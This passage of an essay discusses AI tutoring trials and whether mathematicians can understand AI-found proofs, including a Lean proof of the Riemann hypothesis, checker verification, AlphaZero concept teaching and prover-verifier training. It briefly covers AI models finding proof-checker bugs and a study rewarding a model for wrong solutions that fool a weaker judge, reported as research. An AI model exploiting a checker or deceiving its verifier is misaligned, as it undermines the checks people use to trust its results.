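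This creates a conflict for developers. Someone who wants an answer will like an assistant that gives it at once, but will learn more from a tutor that withholds it, though this may annoy them. An oracle would need to determine which of the two a person wants, and people may not always choose what is best for them.

Learners are also poor judges of what they have gained. Knowledge at Wharton reports that pupils in the Turkish trial who used AI overestimated how much they had learned. In Contractor and Reyes's study, students who had not been allowed to use AI guessed that it would have raised their scores on the later test by 25.5 points, over six times the measured effect. Students who had been allowed to use it guessed 3.0 points, which was close to the measured effect. Only later tests without AI can show how much people have learned, but just three of the 37 studies that Strohmaier and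 colleagues combined included a delayed test.

### A trial that could settle the question

A convincing trial would randomly assign people to spend the same amount of time studying examples alone, reading a good textbook, learning from the AI system or learning one to one from a skilled teacher. The AI system would have to work out its own explanations, with nobody supplying solutions or editing its messages. Everyone would then solve new problems without help, immediately after the lesson and again at least a month later. Some problems should look quite different from those in the lesson, as the water pipes did in Ai and colleagues' trial.

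The system would have to beat studying examples alone to meet Michie's standard, and it would also have to beat the teacher, by more than chance could produce, to show that it explains better than humans. Detecting a gap of 0.04, as in the earlier example, would take about 1,600 people across the four groups. *StudentBench* recruited more than that in two months, so a trial of this size is feasible. The organisers should repeat the trial in several subjects and report results for beginners and stronger learners separately, because an explanation can help one group and confuse the other without this showing in the average.

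Researchers should also let some people use the system however they like, without instructions. If only people who follow a carefully planned lesson learn more, part of the gain comes from the planning, and the public would gain less than the trial suggests.

Finally, the lessons should include some topics that the system gets wrong. A clear explanation of a false claim would teach people the mistake, and they might apply it to new problems. The better a system teaches, the more harm its errors can do, so the organisers should count what people wrongly learned against what they gained.

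## Whether people can understand answers that no person has found

In all the trials of AI tutors, the tutors taught things that people already understood, such as school mathematics and surface tension. If an oracle answered a question that nobody had answered before, no human teacher could explain the answer when the oracle's explanation failed. Mathematicians faced this problem in autumn 2026, when AI systems proved several famous conjectures with arguments that nobody could follow.

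### A proof in 17 million lines

The Riemann hypothesis concerns how regularly prime numbers occur. Around a large number $x$, roughly one number in $\ln x$ is prime. Adding up these chances gives an estimate, $\mathrm{li}(x)$, of how many primes there are up to $x$. One form of the hypothesis is that the true count, $N(x)$, always stays close to this estimate:

$$|N(x) - \mathrm{li}(x)| < \frac{\sqrt{x}\,\ln x}{8\pi} \quad \text{for all } x \ge 2657$$

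There are 50,847,534 primes up to a billion. The estimate is 1,701 too high, well within the limit of about 26,000. Computers could check any number of such cases without showing that the rule always holds.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a formal proof in Lean, found with Claude, of the Riemann Hypothesis and a more general hypothesis about primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof has 175,187 files and about 17 million lines.

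Alpöge published only a four-page note with the claimed proof. Maier (2026) reports in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the argument derives from a method for counting the solutions of equations in finite number systems. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting a zero where it vanishes ten times over as ten. So if a polynomial of that degree vanishes ten times over at every solution, there are at most 100 solutions. For ordinary whole numbers, "vanishing ten times over" has no obvious meaning. Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating it with a long chain of constructions called theta lifts. A reader who knows school algebra can follow this summary up to the limit of 100 solutions, but it names theta lifts without explaining them.

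Alpöge at first said that a written version of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages and was too unreadable to post. According to *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026), he admitted three days later that this figure was a joke and that the real length was 60,000 pages. At 30 pages a day, that would still take five and a half years to read. Alpöge also said he couldn't produce anything readable, and he concedes in his note that he has not mastered large parts of the argument.

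AI proofs can arrive in other ways. Anthropic describes an earlier result in the same area of mathematics, which Claude offered to write up as a paper. Alpöge and a colleague then studied the work to understand what was new.

### What a proof checker guarantees

Lean has a small core program, the kernel, that checks every step of a proof against fixed rules of logic. Nobody has to read the proof or trust whoever wrote it. The day after Alpöge's release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) expressed "full confidence" that the proof was correct. (Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics.) The volunteers had checked four things:

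- **The formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis.** It was already in Mathlib before the proof existed, thanks to a project described in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have tailored it.
- **The code compiles.** Dozens of people ran it and got the same result.
- **It proves that statement and not a subtly altered one.** Two independent tools compared them.
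- **It doesn't exploit a fault in Lean.** Several checkers by different programmers accepted the proof. Two of them come with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a false one.

The last check mattered because AI models had become good at finding bugs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026), by the programmer who wrote one of the checkers, describes a spate of bugs found in Lean's kernel and its rivals during 2026. Breitner hasn't seen an AI agent exploit such a bug without being asked to. On the day of the release, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson noted in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that no AI result with a Lean certificate had yet needed retracting, while several without one had.

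The guarantee covers only the formal proof. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that in October, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe moving fluids, did not match the written proof. When the two differ, the formal proof can be valid while the written argument contains a mistake. Likewise, an oracle could have a certificate for its answer but give a faulty explanation.

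The certificate also gives no insight. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, whose list of questions the volunteers had followed, said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". McBurnett (2026) quotes him in *After the heroes*, while surveying what people did next with the proof.

### Attempts to make it readable

Volunteers first tried deleting code that the proof didn't need, but *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026) reports that this would have removed at most about 8% of the code and that the trimmed version never compiled. Rewriting the code worked far better. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, released a compact edition of about 76,000 lines and a more readable one of about 300,000. Rubinstein ran the compact edition through six kernels, and all accepted it.

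Jay estimates that the compact edition corresponds to fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics, based on the joke figure of 250,000 pages. Using 60,000 pages instead gives about 310. Neither estimate means much, because the compact code contains more per line.

Several people have also used AI to write accounts in ordinary mathematical prose. Rubinstein's 265-page working draft reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen other statements but doesn't prove any of them outright. McBurnett also lists Rubinstein's 45-page outline of the shortened proof, an interactive map by Bartosz Naskręcki, and a 73-page account by Jimmie Adriazola that identifies the steps taken on trust. None of the written accounts on McBurnett's list is a complete proof that people can read. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge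 lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne, a number theorist, talk about the proof.

This is still fast progress for two weeks. Aaronson had expected mathematicians to need years to reconstruct the ideas for themselves. He may still be right, since shortening a proof is easier than understanding it. Current models also seem to be worse at explaining proofs than at finding them. Terence Tao called their record on explanation "decidedly mixed" in his lecture *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026). Idrissi similarly complains that models spend several paragraphs on elementary details and hide the key point in a turn of phrase.

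### Whether an unreadable proof is worth having

In *After Math*, the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede (2026) distinguish a logical notion of proof, which a machine can check, from an intelligible one, which people can grasp, share and build on. The two used to go together because nobody could produce an enormous logical proof without first having the ideas behind it. AI has separated them, and De Toffoli and Duede think an answer is not a real solution unless it has both.

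*AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* also argues that a mathematician can in principle go through a proof alone, without relying on anyone's word, and that this is part of what makes proof special. But this point partly favours formal proofs. Very few people could check a long human proof in modern number theory, so nearly everyone takes it on trust. Jay reports that an ordinary computer with 12 cores can rebuild the compact edition in one or two hours. People who run Lean are trusting software, but they can run several checkers.

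A proof can be readable without being correct. On the same day as Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a rival 940-page proof that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. People could read it, but about ninety volunteers and their coding agents found 293 statements that were false as printed. They also found that the argument depended on a step equivalent to the hypothesis it was meant to prove. De Toffoli and Duede accept that intelligible arguments can fail this way, and they give older examples.

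Other writers think correctness has value by itself. Idrissi argues that knowing a statement is true can be enormously useful even if the proof isn't illuminating, although he would not consider the work finished. The mathematician Stepan Nesterov (2026) points out in *Can AI truly prove anything?* that people already use programs that nobody understands. His example is a neural network that tells cats from dogs, which works even though no one can look at its numbers and say how.

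How much a bare answer is worth depends on what people want it for. Thousands of published results assume the Riemann hypothesis, and those results are now theorems. Gary Miller's test for primes, for example, relies on the more general version that Alpöge also proved. It tries a number $n$ against every base up to $2(\ln n)^2$, or about 106,000 bases for a 100-digit number. If the general hypothesis is true, the test never makes a mistake, and a programmer can rely on that without understanding theta lifts.

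De Toffoli and Duede's argument is much stronger for the Navier–Stokes problem than for the Riemann hypothesis, because mathematicians valued the Navier–Stokes problem mainly for the ideas they expected to find while trying to solve it. Before it was solved, Tao (2026) wrote that the answer would hardly change how anyone models the weather, and he feared that an AI solution could spoil the problem as a source of further advances.

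### Bad writing and unfamiliar ideas

OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, released in October 2026, was hard to follow for two reasons. The conjecture is that a certain kind of puzzle is hard to solve even approximately. Each puzzle has many points to colour, and for each linked pair, the colour of one point determines what the other should be. No efficient method can tell puzzles in which nearly every link can be satisfied from those in which hardly any can, unless efficient methods exist for a huge range of problems that computer scientists believe have none. The conjecture also has a consequence for the problem of splitting a network in two to cut as many connections as possible. A standard method always cuts at least 87.8% of the maximum possible number, and the conjecture implies that no efficient method can guarantee noticeably more.

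Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for years. In messages included in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), she called the paper so badly written that it was impossible to read without AI help. Some of the claims she needed were scattered through it, and OpenAI's Astra model assembled them when she asked. But she also said that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", unlike either of the two codes specialists would have expected.

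Better writing can solve only the first of these problems. Gasarch (2026) reports in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* that the computer scientist Lance Fortnow asked Claude for a better-written version and got one. But a clear description of a strange construction doesn't explain why anyone would think of trying it. Moshkovitz suspects there may be another proof that uses a more natural code. If so, people could eventually understand why the conjecture is true without learning how the AI system first proved it.

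### What programmers can teach mathematicians

Formal proofs are a kind of program, so research on how people understand code may help explain how they understand proofs. In the 1980s, Stan Letovsky studied transcripts of programmers thinking aloud as they worked on software. He also wrote a program that searched code for familiar patterns and replaced each one with a reference to a library. In *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, Letovsky (2026) suggests that once readers share a library of concepts and a proof no longer repeats itself, the shorter the proof is, the easier it is to understand.

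The Riemann proof partly supports this. Only 6.6% of the original code belonged to the final argument, and the rest built the tools it needed. Many of those tools were established theories that Lean's library lacked, so a specialist who already knew them would have much less to learn than the line count implies.

But the two shortened editions are evidence against judging by size alone. The one made for readers is four times as long as the one made for brevity, with a clearer structure and far more comments. Letovsky allows that there may be other criteria. Grant Sanderson, who makes popular mathematics videos, proposes one in *If math is more than proof* (2026). A "motivated explanation" must answer "how would you think of that?" and introduce a new construction only after the reader has seen the problem it solves. Such an explanation is often longer, because it may begin with a simple idea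 that fails.

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

The clearest attempt to teach experts what a machine has learned comes from chess. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts inside the network of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught chess program, and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

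They compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred in a position with a worse line that it had considered. They then searched for a direction $v$ in the network's internal numbers that separated the two at every step $t$:

$$v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-}$$

where $z_t^{+}$ are the network's internal numbers along the better line and $z_t^{-}$ are those along the worse one. A direction that does this could represent the idea behind the better plan, or it could be an accident. The researchers therefore kept only concepts that they could teach to an early version of AlphaZero by showing it examples. They also looked for concepts that matched patterns in AlphaZero's games better than patterns in human games.

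The grandmasters first tried puzzles that illustrated the concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's moves in those positions and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new puzzles.

This is good evidence that people can learn things from a machine that no person knew before. It is weaker evidence about explanation, because the grandmasters received examples with no verbal explanation of what they had in common. The study also had only four participants and no comparison group, so it is hard to tell whether they learned the concepts or got used to puzzles in which the right answer was whatever AlphaZero would play. Measuring the explanatory effect would require another group that studied AlphaZero games the researchers had not selected.

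### Training a model to be checkable

Developers can also reward a model for solutions that others can check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner and colleagues (2024) had a strong OpenAI model write solutions to school mathematics problems and a much weaker model judge them. The researchers sometimes rewarded the strong model for correct solutions that convinced the judge, and sometimes for wrong solutions that fooled it. Between rounds, they retrained the judge to catch the wrong solutions.

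"Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs" found that training a model only for correct answers made its solutions harder for people to check. People with little time made nearly twice as many mistakes in judging them. When the model also had to convince a weaker model that judged its solutions, people became better at telling its correct solutions from wrong ones. However, its accuracy improved only about half as much as that of a model trained only to be correct.

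The problems were easy and had known answers, so the experiment doesn't show that the method would work for a new theorem. Later work moved to harder arguments. For *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek trained one model to grade written proofs and another to write proofs that earned high grades. This training rewards rigour, but a rigorous proof can still be very hard to follow.

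Kirchner and colleagues' judge was useful because it had some of the same limits as a hurried person. Lean's kernel doesn't have those limits, so being easy to follow doesn't help a proof pass, even if the proof is 17 million lines long. One way to avoid the loss of accuracy is to let a system find any proof it can and then rewrite it for readers, as Sernau and colleagues did. The kernel can check the rewritten proof if it is also in Lean, but not if it is in English.

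### Whether every truth has a short explanation

A first proof is often long because nobody has tidied it. The original Riemann proof was more than 200 times as long as the version that replaced it five days later. New concepts can shorten a subject much further. In the 1820s, Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves equations of the fifth degree. Mathematicians have largely forgotten that proof, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), whereas Évariste Galois's way of thinking about such equations transformed algebra.

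However, tidying can't always succeed. Suppose the shortest proof of any provable statement were never longer than some limit we could calculate, such as a billion times the length of the statement. A computer could then decide whether any statement was provable by trying every text up to that limit. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this for mathematics in general. So whatever limit anyone calculates, some short statements have only proofs that are longer than the limit.

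That argument shows that such statements exist, but not whether a particular theorem is one of them. A possible example involves colouring whole numbers red or blue so that no three numbers with $a^2 + b^2 = c^2$ all have the same colour. In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek proved that this can be done for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for those up to 7,825, using a computer search that produced 200 terabytes of data. Nobody has found a reason for the number 7,825 that doesn't amount to trying the possibilities, or proved that no such reason exists.

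Whether a short proof exists also depends on the concepts available. Anyone can see that eleven pigeons don't fit into ten holes with one in each. But Armin Haken proved in 1985 that in resolution, a simple logical system behind many automatic provers, the length of the shortest proof grows exponentially with the number of pigeons. Resolution has no way to count, and a system that can count proves the same fact in a few lines. New concepts may likewise give short proofs of some theorems that now look too hard for people to understand. Alpöge thinks the main lesson of his proof is that mathematicians still lack the right concepts.

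Even a proof with no known short form may have a short outline. The four-colour theorem is that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. Its best-known modern proof shows that any smallest exception would have to contain at least one of 633 arrangements, and that none of them can occur in such a map. People can understand this strategy completely and leave the 633 cases to a computer.

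People may not be able to understand perfect play in some chess endgames. Programmers have calculated it for every position with seven pieces or fewer, and some wins take more than 500 moves. Like Deutsch's oracle, the resulting database gives the best move in any of these positions without explaining why it is best. Strong players who study the longest wins can see little purpose in most of the moves.

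### What a system would have to show

An explaining oracle should leave experts able to work with the ideas behind a result that no person has found. To test this, examiners could give some specialists the system's explanation of a new theorem and others only the formal proof. Both groups would then try, without AI, to reconstruct the main argument, find a false step that the examiners had inserted, and prove a related theorem that the explanation didn't mention. The company Axiom extended the method of the Riemann proof to further families of numbers within ten days, assuming three published theorems. But AI did much of the work, so this shows that the method can be reused, not yet that people understand it.

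The explanation would also have to match the proof. Each claim in the text could link to a formal statement that a checker has accepted, and someone would need to confirm that the two mean the same thing. If the system couldn't justify a step in readable form, it should list the gap, as Rubinstein's draft does with its thirteen hypotheses. Sanderson warns that "There will never be Lean for motivated explanations", so people would still have to judge whether each new idea seems motivated.

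Examiners should include some results that have no known short explanation. If someone asks why the colouring fails at 7,825, a good system would describe how the search worked and admit that nobody knows a simpler reason. A system that gave a simple reason it couldn't prove would be making it up.
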